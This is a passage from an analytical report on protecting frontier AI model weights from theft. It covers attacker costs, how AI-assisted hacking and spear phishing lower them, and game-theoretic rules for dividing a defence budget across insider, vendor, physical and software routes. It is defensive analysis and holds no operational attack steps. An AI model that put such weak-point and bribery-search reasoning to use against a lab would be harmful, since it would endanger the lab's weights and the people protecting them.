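Published prices are a second source of numbers. Individual zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to the 2024 RAND figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat. Prices at the top of the market have risen. *Price of zero-day exploits rises as companies harden products against hackers* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2024) reported that the broker Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for ways into an iPhone. Its highest offer in 2019 was $3 million. The three bribes in the table come from cases that the US Department of Justice announced.

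| Item | Price | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One zero-day, depending on the product | $10,000 to $2.5 million | 2024 |
| A way into an iPhone, as offered by Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million | 2024 |
| Offer to a Tesla employee to install malicious software | $1 million | 2020 |
| Payments to one AT&T employee, over five years, in a scheme to unlock phones | $428,500 | 2019 |
| Payments to a US Navy sailor for military information | $14,866 | 2024 |

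The two price ranges overlap, so they don't show that attacking people is always cheaper than attacking software, or the reverse. One of the cheapest zero-days could use up an OC2 attacker's entire budget. The $2.5 million zero-day costs more than twice an OC3 group's budget.

None of these items closely matches what a thief of model weights would need. A phone exploit would not give access to a data centre, and brokers list what they pay for exploits, which may be less than what their customers pay them. The bribes come from schemes that the authorities discovered, and undetected ones may have cost more or less. A researcher with valuable company shares would presumably want more than a sailor did. An attacker who offers a bribe also risks arrest as well as money. The Tesla employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested the man who had made it.

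### Why a state pays less than the market price

Even with an accurate price for an attack tool, a defender can overestimate what an attack costs a state. RAND gives the example of an analyst who estimates that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. A state may already have such a flaw, along with the staff and equipment to use it. Attacking one more target would then cost it far less than $500,000. If the state used the flaw in 20 operations, the $500,000 would average out to $25,000 per operation.

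Flaws can last long enough for this. An earlier RAND study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and someone else publicly disclosing it. But each use risks the victim noticing and reporting the flaw, so a state has reason to save its best zero-days for important targets, which might well include frontier weights.

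A bribe buys one person's help at one organisation, so each new target needs another bribe. Comparing market prices may therefore overstate how expensive software is for a state relative to bribery. But some human routes are also reusable. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a state that trains agents to get jobs in sensitive organisations can draw on people it prepared years before it chose a particular lab.

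An analyst can deal with this by giving each leaf of the tree two costs, one for acquiring an ability and one for each use of it. A criminal group starting from scratch pays both, while a well-equipped state mostly pays the second. A defence that makes an ability expensive to acquire may therefore have little effect on a state that already has it. RAND says its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. A lab's own government may have cheaper options, because it can use its legal and physical power at home.

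### The cost of finding the weak point

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley raised a different objection in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Many internet users neglect basic precautions, so if attackers always found the weakest point, far more of these users would come to harm. Herley argues that attackers don't always find it because looking costs money. Some attacks, such as mass e-mails, cost almost the same however many people they reach, but others require work on each victim. An attacker who works on each victim reaches far fewer people and has to make more from each. If the attacker reaches a thousandth as many at the same total cost, each must bring in a thousand times as much on average. Most people aren't worth that much to an attacker, so they escape despite poor defences.

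Herley argues that studying an individual target is worthwhile when value is concentrated in a few targets and the attacker can see which ones they are. Frontier labs meet both conditions, because they are few and publicly known, and each holds weights that cost a great deal to produce. Spending $1 million to study one lab's defences would use up an OC3 group's budget but only a tenth of an OC4 operation's. A lab shouldn't expect a state to overlook it the way a fraudster overlooks most internet users. Herley's effect may still protect it against amateurs who attack at random, because they have no particular reason to look for its weak points.

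The difficulty of searching also matters inside the lab, particularly on human routes. An attacker may know that someone would take a bribe without knowing who. Suppose that each employee approached has a 20% chance of accepting, a 50% chance of reporting the offer, and a 30% chance of quietly refusing. If the attacker keeps trying until someone accepts or reports it, the chance of success is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, however much money is available. If the lab raises the chance of a report to 70% and the chance of acceptance stays at 20%, the attacker's chance of success falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7), or 22%, because finding the right person is riskier even though employees are no harder to bribe.

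Searching for weaknesses in software carries less of this risk, and AI is making it much cheaper.

### How AI changes the prices

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combined automated tools that security teams had originally built to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. The NCSC said that the tools exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

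This weakens Herley's objection, which assumes that searching takes a lot of effort. The NCSC warned that attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A lab that relied partly on nobody bothering to look is now less secure, even if its own defences haven't changed.

Martin reports that the tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC cautioned that future versions might be stealthier. Someone stealing weights would usually want to go unnoticed, so for now the price of a noisy attack probably understates the price of a quiet one.

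More capable attacks may become cheap too. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no planted flaw. The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. An earlier NCSC assessment had judged it highly likely that AI tools would let more states and other groups break into systems. The budgets in the OC classes will therefore buy more than they used to. An amateur with $1,000 and a capable model may no longer belong in OC1, because RAND defines the classes by what an operation can do.

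AI also makes deception cheaper. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 101 volunteers received deceptive e-mails. Among those sent messages that AI had researched and written individually, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for messages by human experts. In a comparison group that received generic messages, 12% clicked. The experiment measured clicks, not thefts, but AI did the research on each target that once required a person and made such e-mails expensive.

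AI helps attackers less with bribery. A model might help them find people with debts or grievances, but it doesn't obviously reduce the sum those people would demand or the chance that they report the offer.

The weakest link can change because the costs of different attacks fall at different rates. Suppose an attack through software costs $100,000, deceiving an employee costs $60,000 and bribing one costs $80,000. If AI cuts the cost of the software attack to $20,000 and deception to $30,000 but leaves the bribe unchanged, software replaces deception as the cheapest route, and the attacker's lowest cost falls by two thirds. Further training against deception would then not raise that lowest cost, even if the training worked.

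Defenders can use the same technology to find flaws first. The head of the NCSC describes technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project fixing more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If this continues, a state's stock of secret flaws should lose value sooner, which would raise the cost of each use. But a fix helps only after the lab installs it. Martin also reports that an NCSC official expected AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

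The experts did not fully anticipate this. In 2024 RAND marked seven of its 38 vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and attacks specific to AI systems. None of the four vectors that run unauthorised code was on that list, although AI has since made it much cheaper to find and exploit ordinary software flaws. The workshop for the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took place in May 2025, more than a year before the attacks that the NCSC described. Analysts should therefore date any score or price on a tree and revise it when attackers gain new tools.

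Moving stolen weights out may also be getting easier, since researchers found in 2026 that compressing them reduces the amount of data a thief has to transfer.

### The thefts nobody hears about

Records of actual thefts would be better evidence than expert opinion, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public cases up to December 2025. The NCSC's November 2026 warning, as Martin reports it, concerns intrusions in many sectors and doesn't mention stolen weights. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models show that weights can get out, but they are weak evidence of what a secret theft would cost. Some prosecutions involve know-how rather than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of a man accused of uploading a technology company's confidential information before leaving to start his own business.

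A theft becomes public only if the victim notices it and someone discloses it. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Suppose that labs notice one theft in five and that one in ten of those becomes public. Each theft then has a 2% chance of becoming public. If there had been five thefts, the chance that none of them was publicly known would be 0.98⁵, or about 90%. These rates are invented, but if the real ones are anywhere near them, the absence of publicly known thefts is very weak evidence that a lab's weights are safe.

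The record also over-represents attackers who are easily noticed. Someone who posts a model online reveals the leak, while a state that wants to use the weights has good reason to keep the theft secret. Defenders also catch noisy tools more often than patient agents. A lab that set the values on its tree by counting known incidents would therefore overestimate the difficulty of the quiet routes, which the best-resourced attackers are most likely to prefer.

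## Dividing the defence budget among the routes

A defender who has a rough cost for each route can calculate how to divide a budget among them. The calculation is short, but most people given a similar problem in experiments have chosen a different division.

### Raising the cheapest routes to a common level

Suppose that route i costs the attacker cᵢ, and that each unit the defender spends on it adds eᵢ to that cost. If the defender spends xᵢ on the route, the attacker must pay cᵢ + eᵢxᵢ to use it. An attacker who can compare routes takes the cheapest, so a defender with a budget B should choose the amounts that

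maximise min(c₁ + e₁x₁, …, cₙ + eₙxₙ), where x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ B.

The levelling rule solves this by raising the cheapest routes to a common level L and spending nothing on routes that already cost the attacker L or more. Each route below L needs spending of (L − cᵢ) ÷ eᵢ. The total grows as L rises, so the best level is the one that uses exactly the whole budget. Money spent on a route above L would have to come from a route at L, which would then become the attacker's cheapest.

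Here is an invented example, in millions of dollars, with a budget of 2.

| Route | Cost to the attacker | Added per million spent | Spending under levelling | Cost after levelling | Cost after an equal split | Cost with everything on software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Vendor | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Physical entry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
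| Software | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 | 5 |
| **Cheapest route** | **0.3** | | | **1.8** | **0.8** | **0.3** |

The first 0.5 million goes on insiders, which raises the attacker's cost on that route to 0.8 million, the same as on the vendor route. After that, the defender has to raise both together. Adding 1 million to the attacker's cost on both routes takes 1 million of spending on insiders and 0.5 million on vendors, so the remaining 1.5 million raises both to 1.8 million. An equal split would spend half the budget on physical entry and software, which the attacker was not going to use, and spending the whole budget on software would leave the cost of the attacker's cheapest route unchanged.

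Defences against the insider route receive three quarters of the money, although a million spent on vendors adds twice as much to the attacker's cost. Once two routes are level, the one where each million adds less to that cost needs more money to stay level. A manager who funded projects by their return would have started with the vendors and left the insider route at 0.3.

Raising the level also gets more expensive as more routes need money.

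| Common level | Routes that need money | Budget needed to reach the top of the range | Rise in the level per extra million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | Insider | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 to 2 | Insider, vendor | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| 2 to 4 | Insider, vendor, physical entry | 7.3 | 0.40 |
| Above 4 | All four | No upper limit | 0.22 |

Defenders can rarely buy protection in the exact amounts this calculation calls for. If the only vendor programme on sale costs 0.8 million, the defender has 1.2 million left for insiders and reaches a level of 1.5 instead of 1.8. The second million spent on a route may also add less protection than the first. Levelling still works in that case, as long as the defender uses the actual cost of bringing each route up to L.

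Wrong estimates do more damage. Suppose the defender believes the vendor route costs the attacker 2, when it really costs 0.8. The calculation then allocates 1.82 million to insiders, 0.12 million to physical entry and 0.06 million to vendors. The defender thinks every route costs at least 2.12, but the attacker can come through a vendor for 0.92. A lab should therefore repeat the calculation using lower values for the costs it is least sure of. It can also hold back some money to spend after it has seen an attack.

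RAND's security levels are a practical form of levelling, because each level sets protections across all the routes against one class of attacker.

### Attackers who can fail and try another route

The example assumes that the attacker picks one route and succeeds. Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, proved a version of the levelling rule for an attacker whose attempts may fail. They studied series systems, which stop working if any one component fails. The attacker tries the components in turn until an attempt succeeds or no components are left, and aims to minimise the expected cost of the whole campaign.

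Such an attacker starts with the route that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success. Suppose route A costs 1 and works 50% of the time, while route B costs 3 and works 60% of the time. Their ratios are 2 and 5. Starting with A costs 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 on average, because the attacker needs B only if A fails. Starting with B costs 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average.

If money is equally effective on every component, the defender should therefore equalise these ratios, not just the costs. This can change which route needs money first. An insider who costs 0.3 to approach but cooperates only 20% of the time has a ratio of 1.5. A vendor attack that costs 0.8 and works 80% of the time has a ratio of 1, so the vendor route needs money first even though the insider costs less to approach.

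If spending strengthens some components more than others, the component that most attracts the attacker may not be the best one to spend on first. In the example with A and B, suppose that one unit of spending adds 1 to the cost of attacking A or 4 to the cost of attacking B. Spending it on A raises the attacker's expected cost from 2.5 to 3.5. Spending it on B raises the expected cost to 4.5, even though the attacker reaches B only half the time. Azaiez and Bier add that if the attacker can make only one attempt, it may be best to defend only the most attractive components, however cheap it would be to improve the others. A lab therefore has to judge whether its attacker could try another route after failing. An employee caught copying files probably couldn't, but a foreign intelligence service usually could.

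Their result for joint steps is that if an attacker has to complete several steps that cost the same, the defender should strengthen the hardest one first. Suppose a thief must both reach a storage system and obtain a key. Attempts to reach the system succeed 90% of the time, attempts to obtain the key succeed 20% of the time, and each attempt costs 1. A sensible thief tries for the key first, to avoid paying to reach the system in vain, and expects to spend 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. Making the key attempt cost 2 raises this to 2.2. Making the storage attempt cost 2 raises it only to 1.4, because the thief gets that far only 20% of the time. This assumes the thief can choose the order. If the key is inside the storage system, the storage attempt has to come first and the argument changes.

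Azaiez and Bier assume that the attacker sees every defence before starting. This is cautious because an attacker who knows less can only choose worse, which raises the average cost of the attack. They also assume that the attacker's cost rises linearly with the defender's spending. They think this fits protections that an attacker must disable one after another, or budgets too small for diminishing returns to show.

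### Layers on every route

Levelling treats each route separately, so the defender pays again for every route that needs raising. A common layer raises the cost of every route with one purchase. Suppose the defender in the first example can buy a layer for 1.5 million that adds 1.6 million to the attacker's cost on each route. The insider route now costs the attacker 1.9 million, a vendor 2.4 million, physical entry 3.6 million and software 5.6 million. The defender spends the remaining 0.5 million on the insider route, which raises its cost to 2.4 million as well. The attacker's cheapest option then costs 2.4 million, compared with 1.8 million under levelling alone.

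A layer is worth buying if it adds more to the level than is lost by having less money for the other defences. Here the full 2 million would reach a level of 1.8 without the layer, and the 0.5 million left after buying it would reach 0.8, so a layer that costs 1.5 million is worth buying if it adds more than 1.

A larger budget strengthens the case for layers, because separate spending has to raise more routes at once. A layer that cost the same but added only 0.9 would be a poor purchase with a budget of 2 million but a good one with 7.3 million. At the larger budget, separate spending would reach a level of 4, while buying the layer and spending the rest on levelling the routes would reach 4.3.

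A spare copy of the weights that a vendor holds outside the layer can cancel this gain. If the defender knows about the copy, they can spend the remaining 0.5 million on the vendor route, raising it from 0.8 to 1.8, which is what levelling achieved without the layer. If they don't know, they will spend the money on the insider route and leave the vendor route at 0.8, a worse result than if they had never bought the layer.

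The people who run the layer may be able to bypass it. An administrator who can switch off the monitoring of outgoing transfers avoids the extra 1.6, so the route still costs that insider 0.8 after the defender has spent the last 0.5 million on it. A two-person rule for changing the layer's settings would make the insider find an accomplice, so part of the money for a common layer should probably go on controls over the people who run it.

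### When the prize is worth more than any reachable level

A higher level deters attackers only if it exceeds what they can spend or what the prize is worth to them. In the example, levelling to 1.8 million puts every route beyond an OC3 attacker's budget of 1 million, which an equal split fails to do. Raising every route to the 10 million that an OC4 attacker can spend would take 34.3 million, about 17 times the defender's budget. The higher level of 2.4 million reached with the common layer is still well within an OC4 attacker's budget.

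Azaiez and Bier acknowledge that raising the attacker's cost is only a stand-in for deterring attacks. Defenders can waste money by raising that cost far beyond what any attacker could pay. The approach also suits some computer attacks badly because they cost the attacker almost nothing. For those, the chance of success is a more sensible measure.

Suppose the weights are worth 10 million to an attacker whose cheapest route costs 2.4 million. An attack that always succeeds yields a profit of 7.6 million. If the defender has probability d of catching the attacker before the copy leaves, the expected profit in millions falls to 10(1 − d) − 2.4, which is positive until d reaches 76%. If getting caught costs the attacker a further 5 million, a detection chance of just over half is enough to eliminate the expected profit. Prison might be a penalty of that size for an employee, but a state working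 from abroad may lose little by being caught.

Detection is useful even when it does not deter the attacker. If the theft would cost the lab 100 million, raising the chance of stopping it from 30% to 50% cuts the expected loss from 70 million to 50 million. Raising the attacker's cost from 1.8 million to 2.4 million saves the lab nothing if the attack goes ahead anyway. To protect weights, the lab has to detect the theft before the copy leaves.

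The lab can also reduce what it would lose if an attack succeeds. If it encrypts the stored weights, a thief who copies the files without the key can't run the model. In containment, giving a model fewer permissions limits the damage it can do before someone stops it.

In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) calculated how an attacker's effort changes as defences improve. In their model, the attacker can make any number of independent attempts, each costing c and succeeding with probability s, for a gain of G. Attacking stops being worthwhile when s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), where e ≈ 2.718. They call the defensive spending needed to reach this threshold the "price of deterrence".

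In one of their examples, the gain is 10, an attempt costs 1, and an attempt on the undefended system works 75% of the time. The attacker then does best with about 1.9 units of effort. As the defender spends more, this effort rises to a peak of 3.7 when spending reaches 2.15, then falls to zero at 6.88. The attacker's overall chance of success falls throughout, from 93% with no defence to 63% when effort peaks. A lab that sees more attempts after improving its security therefore shouldn't conclude that the improvement failed.

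The cost of deterrence depends heavily on how much the attacker stands to gain. If the gain were 1,000 instead of 10, the same formulas would put the cost at about 749, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would nearly repay the attacker. A lab may be unable to afford to deter a state that values its weights very highly.

### Whether attackers need to succeed only once

After bombing the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying, the IRA told its enemies, "We only have to be lucky once," and said they would have to be lucky every time. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) quotes this statement to explain why a government's targets form a weakest-link system. Security specialists often say much the same about hackers.

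In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects that the saying treats any system with a flaw as insecure. Skilled defenders ask what resources an attack would take and how monitoring could give them more chances to stop it. An attacker who has found a flaw usually has several steps left, and one mistake can alert the defenders. Working more stealthily to avoid this takes time and skill.

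An attacker needs only one of the available routes to work. Along any single route, however, the attacker has to get through every step unnoticed, while the defender needs to notice the attacker at only one. If a route has five steps and the defender has an independent 20% chance of catching the attacker at each, the attacker gets through only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, even though each check is weak by itself.

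Attackers recover much of their advantage if they can keep trying after being caught. Suppose an attacker can try four such routes in turn, with a 33% chance of success on each, and detection ends only the current attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then 1 − 0.67⁴, or 80%. After a first detection, the lab therefore needs to close that route, find out who was behind the attempt, and watch the other routes more closely.

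Five checks may give the defender only one real chance to catch an attacker if they all send their alarms to the same overworked analyst, or run on a single system that the attacker can disable. Gaynor warns that a defender who overestimates detection or underestimates the attacker can reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, and recommends testing defences with simulated attacks instead of guessing how hard they are to beat.

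### Contests over many routes

In the calculations so far, a given amount of defence has a fixed effect. Economists also study contests, in which the result on each route depends on what both sides spend there. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. In their model, each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there, and the outcome on each front is independent of the others.

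*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) showed that this game has a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone. Let v_D be the value of complete success to the defender, v_A the value of the attacker's prize and n the number of fronts. If v_D is at least (n − 1)v_A, the defender spends the same amount on every front, the attacker attacks them all equally, and the defender holds each one with probability v_D ÷ (v_A + v_D).

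With v_D = 200 and v_A = 40, the defender has a five-in-six chance of holding each front. The chance of holding every front is 69% with two fronts, 48% with four and 33% with six. With seven fronts the condition fails, and the defender's best strategy is to give up and spend nothing one time in six. Clark and Konrad conclude that many fronts can reduce the defender's payoff to zero, even if the defender has an advantage on each.

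A lab is unlikely to decide at random whether to defend its weights, so the more useful lesson is that closing a route can be worth more than hardening it. In this example, going from four fronts to two raises the defender's chance of success by 21 percentage points, without any improvement on the remaining fronts. A lab can close a route by deleting spare copies of the weights or ending a vendor's access.

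The attacker's advantage depends on how much it helps to outspend the other side. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) represents this with a parameter m, the intensity of the contest. If the defender spends t on a component and the attacker spends T, the component survives with probability tᵐ ÷ (tᵐ + Tᵐ). Suppose the defender spends 2 and the attacker 1 on each of four routes. With m = 1, the defender holds each route two thirds of the time and all four only 20% of the time, but with m = 4 these figures rise to 94% and 78%.

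Each side in Hausken's model also has its own unit cost of effort on each component. A series system favours the attacker, who can move effort to wherever it works best while the defender has to cover everything. But if the attacker's unit costs are high enough and the contest is intense enough, the attacker gains nothing and the defender gets the full value of the system. Hausken also looks at systems in which the attacker must defeat several components on each route. Adding ever more components to each route favours the defender as much as possible, for any finite number of routes. This supports putting several layers of defence on every route, but Hausken assumes that components are independent, and layers run by the same staff may not be.

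### Defences the attacker cannot see

A burglar can look at a wall before deciding where to climb it, but may not be able to find out which corridor a guard will patrol tonight. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) studies the case in which both sides commit their forces without seeing the other's choice. In the model, whichever side commits more to a target is certain to win it, and the defender wins ties.

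Both sides have to be unpredictable here, because the other side could exploit any fixed plan. If the defender always put 20 on each of four targets, the attacker could win by putting 21 on one of them. If the attacker always chose the same target, the defender could guard only that one. When winning is worth 40 to the attacker and 200 to the defender, the defender puts a random amount between 0 and 40 on every target. One time in five the attacker does nothing, and otherwise it attacks one target chosen at random.

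Suppose a lab has one inspection team and four equally easy routes. If the team always checks the same route, an attacker who knows this can avoid the team by using another. If the team picks a route at random each day, it has a one-in-four chance of checking whichever route the attacker uses. If a theft is worth 10 to the attacker, being caught is a loss of 30, and the team catches anyone on the route it checks, the attacker's expected gain is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0, so random checks remove the incentive to attack without any increase in spending.

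Kovenock and Roberson argue that models with hidden moves suit the defence of information networks and borders, where defenders can conceal their resources or move them quickly. In a lab, these models probably suit audits, searches and the closer review of particular accounts. They suit locks and permanent restrictions less well, because a patient attacker, or one with inside help, can find out about those defences. Insiders may also learn the inspection timetable, so the lab should decide on each inspection late and tell few people. For defences that the attacker can observe, levelling remains the safer guide.

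Visible spending can also give away information. Kovenock and Roberson cite work by Powell on a defender who knows which targets are most vulnerable. The defender wants to protect those targets, but doing so openly reveals to the attacker which ones they are.

### How people divide a budget in experiments

Kovenock and colleagues tested these predictions on 96 students at Purdue University. Pairs of students played attacker and defender over four identical targets, with new pairs in every round. Each student played 40 rounds, some in each role. The attacker's prize was 40 tokens in half of the rounds and 80 in the other half, while the defender's was always 200. Players lost whatever they spent. Some sessions used the lottery rule, which made a player's chance of winning a target equal to their share of the spending on it. In the others, the higher spender won the target, as in an auction.

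| Rule and attacker's prize | Defender covered all four targets | Attacker struck one target or none | Attacker won | Defender's average profit (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 92% | 54% | 51% | 20.6 (32.2) |
| Lottery, 80 | 84% | 51% | 68% | −14.1 (0) |
| Auction, 40 | 87% | 89% | 33% | 36.2 (40) |
| Auction, 80 | 62% | 81% | 68% | 1.7 (0) |

Defenders mostly covered all four targets, as the theory predicts. Under the lottery rule, attackers should also have spread their effort over all four, but more than half the time they attacked one or none. The researchers suggest that people find it natural to concentrate when one success is enough. Attacking a single target earned about the same as attacking all four, but it earned less when the researchers excluded cases of extreme overspending.

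A defender should therefore expect human attackers to concentrate on one route even where theory predicts they will spread out. The experiment is less useful for deciding how to divide a budget between unequal routes, because all four targets were identical and covering them all was correct.

*Network defense and behavioral biases* (Woods, Abdallah and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on unequal protection. Each of 91 Purdue students had 24 units of defence to place on the links of a small network. A computerised attacker saw where the units were and took the weakest path to the node the student had to protect. Each student defended five networks ten times each and could earn money for stopping the attacker. The researchers analysed the results of 87 students because the software had failed to record decision times for the other four.

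In three of the networks, the attacker could choose between two paths, but both ended in the same link, a common layer. In two of these networks, Red and Orange, the best plan was to put all 24 units on that link. In Red, this stopped 73% of attacks, compared with about 55% if the units were divided evenly over all five links. Only 26.4% of the students chose the best plan in Red, and 16.1% did in Orange.

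The third network, Yellow, had the same layout, but the first few units spent on any link were especially effective. The best plan put about 16 units on the shared link and divided the other 8 among the remaining links. So shared layers shouldn't always get the whole budget, particularly if the separate routes still lack cheap basic protections.

Students also spent part of their budget where it could not help. The Blue network had an extra link that created a third path, but this path used links that the defender already had to protect for the other two, so the right amount to put on the extra link was zero. About a third of the students put nothing there, while 46% put more than one unit there on average. In the Green network, one path had five links and the other had two. Each path should have received half the units, but more than half of the students gave more to the longer one, apparently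 because it had more places to put them.

Woods and colleagues attribute much of this to naive diversification, the habit of dividing money evenly among the available options. Investors do the same with pension funds, where it spreads risk. In the experiment, every link protected the same node, so diversifying had no such benefit. Some students also preferred to stop the attacker as early as possible, so they put fewer units on the shared link at the end. Others may have overrated small chances of success. The researchers had measured this tendency separately, but the measure also predicted behaviour in Blue, where the tendency should have made no difference. The measure may therefore partly reflect mathematical ability.

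A lab's spending can depend on how its options are listed in the same way. If a security review has ten headings for software and one for insiders, a manager who gives each heading the same amount will spend ten elevenths of the budget on software. The uneven attack trees that software teams tend to draw could therefore lead to uneven budgets.

The participants were students, not security managers, and practice might correct some of these errors. Spending on the shared link rose slowly over the ten rounds in Red and Orange, and engineering students came closer to the best plan in three of the five networks. Woods and colleagues still expect the biases to matter among professionals. They cite a survey of thirteen studies comparing students with professionals, only one of which found that the professionals behaved more as economic theory predicts. Another study they cite found that security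 professionals calculated expected values better than students but still had systematic biases. Professionals also have to justify their decisions to colleagues, who may find an even split easier to accept. In *Morshed* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2020), some of the same researchers modelled biased decision-makers securing connected systems and found that these decision-makers allocated resources less well than rational ones.

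## Deciding what to fix before an attack and what to fix after

The levelling rule divides a budget once. Most defenders can also spend more later, after an attack has shown which route was easiest. Waiting saves them from paying to protect routes that nobody would have attacked, but some attacks will succeed in the meantime. Waiting makes sense only if the defender can recover from those attacks.

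### A defender who learns from attacks

Böhme and Moore (2010) studied this choice in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, which summarises a model they had presented the year before. A defender owns an asset of value a, which earns a return every round, and faces n threats. The defender can block any threat by paying for the matching defence each round. They know the cost of each defence but can only estimate the cost of each attack, so they rank the threats by expected attack cost. The true cost of each attack is normally distributed around its expected cost, with a standard deviation σ that measures the defender's uncertainty. The attacker knows the true costs.

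Each round has three steps:

1. The defender chooses which threats to close.
2. The attacker finds the open threat with the lowest true cost and uses it, provided the loot is worth the cost.
3. The defender sees which threat the attacker used, and can close it for the next round, put up with the loss, or give up the asset.

Suppose the defender has closed threats 1 and 2 and expects threat 3 to be the next cheapest for an attacker to use. Threat 4 is actually cheaper, so the attacker uses it and the defender then closes it. If threat 3 would actually cost an attacker more than the loot is worth, no attacker will use it, and the defender has avoided paying to close it by waiting.

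In Böhme and Moore's main example, the asset is worth 1,000 and earns 5% a round, or 50. Each successful attack takes 2.5% of the asset's value, or 25. There are 25 threats, with expected costs from 15 to 39 in steps of 1. Each defence costs 1 a round, and each pair of defences in use adds 0.1 because defences can interfere with each other. Running k defences therefore costs k + 0.1 × k(k − 1)/2 a round.

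A defender with no uncertainty knows that exactly eleven threats cost the attacker 25 or less. Closing those eleven costs 16.5 a round and prevents a loss of 25. The return on security spending is the loss avoided minus the spending, divided by the spending, which here is 8.5 ÷ 16.5, or 51.5%. The table compares a defender who chooses once with one who can adapt over 25 rounds.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Choosing once: defences | Rounds with an attack | Return | Adapting: defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return |
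|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

A defender who can choose only once buys one extra defence as a margin when uncertainty is slight, but buys no defences at all at an uncertainty of 4. Under the model's formulas, fourteen defences would cost 23.1 a round but prevent only about 16 a round in losses, because there would still be a 36% chance that some open threat was cheap enough for an attacker to use. Fifteen would cost 25.5 a round, which is more than the defender would lose if attacked every round.

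A defender who can adapt does much better. When uncertainty is 4, they start with 7 defences, close each opening after its first use, and lose about 100 in total to about four successful attacks over the 25 rounds. When uncertainty is 1, adapting leads to more attacks than choosing once, but it raises the return from 31.2% to 52.8% because the defender spends less on unnecessary defences. Böhme and Moore conclude that it can be rational to under-invest at first, even against known threats for which defences exist, so a company that suffers a breach has not necessarily been careless.

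Some defences have a sunk cost, which the defender pays when changing the set of defences and cannot recover. Böhme and Moore found that when uncertainty is moderate, sunk costs make it worth buying more protection at the start. A lab can tighten a file permission in an afternoon, but moving a model to different hardware is expensive once customers depend on the model.

Software errors can cost far more to fix late than early. Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, cite a NASA survey of the cost of correcting errors at different stages of a project. Compared with correcting an error while developers were still setting requirements, correcting it during design cost 5 to 7 times as much, and correcting it after the software was in use cost 100 to 1,000 times as much.

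They also restate that waiting can be rational only if the defender can invest after an attack, is unsure which threats are easiest for the attacker, and faces a fairly small sunk cost when upgrading. Successful attacks must also not be catastrophic.

### When one success is enough

A theft of model weights could well be catastrophic, because closing the route afterwards does not recover the stolen copy. The defender who starts with 7 defences at an uncertainty of 4 expects about four successful attacks. Under the model's formulas, that defender has less than a 1% chance of avoiding a successful attack for all 25 rounds. These odds are acceptable when each successful attack takes 2.5% of the asset, but not when the first one takes everything.

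The following calculation changes one number in Böhme and Moore's example to cover a case they did not calculate.

If a single success takes the whole asset, the loot rises from 25 to 1,000. Even the most expensive threat has an expected cost of only 39, so all 25 are worth attempting. If the defender leaves even one open, they lose the asset and have nothing left to protect with what they learn. Closing all 25 costs 25 + 0.1 × 300 = 55 a round, while the asset earns only 50. Even with full protection, the defender loses 5 a round, so in this model the asset is not viable as run.

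Small changes reverse this result. Full defence would cost only 25 a round if the defences did not interfere with each other. If the defender could remove two of the 25 threats, perhaps by deleting spare copies, closing the other 23 would cost 48.3 and leave a small profit. A common layer that blocked several threats at once could save more. The figure of 55 is therefore not an estimate of what any lab would have to pay. More generally, when the first successful attack is final, the defender can no longer learn from attacks, and removing routes becomes more valuable.

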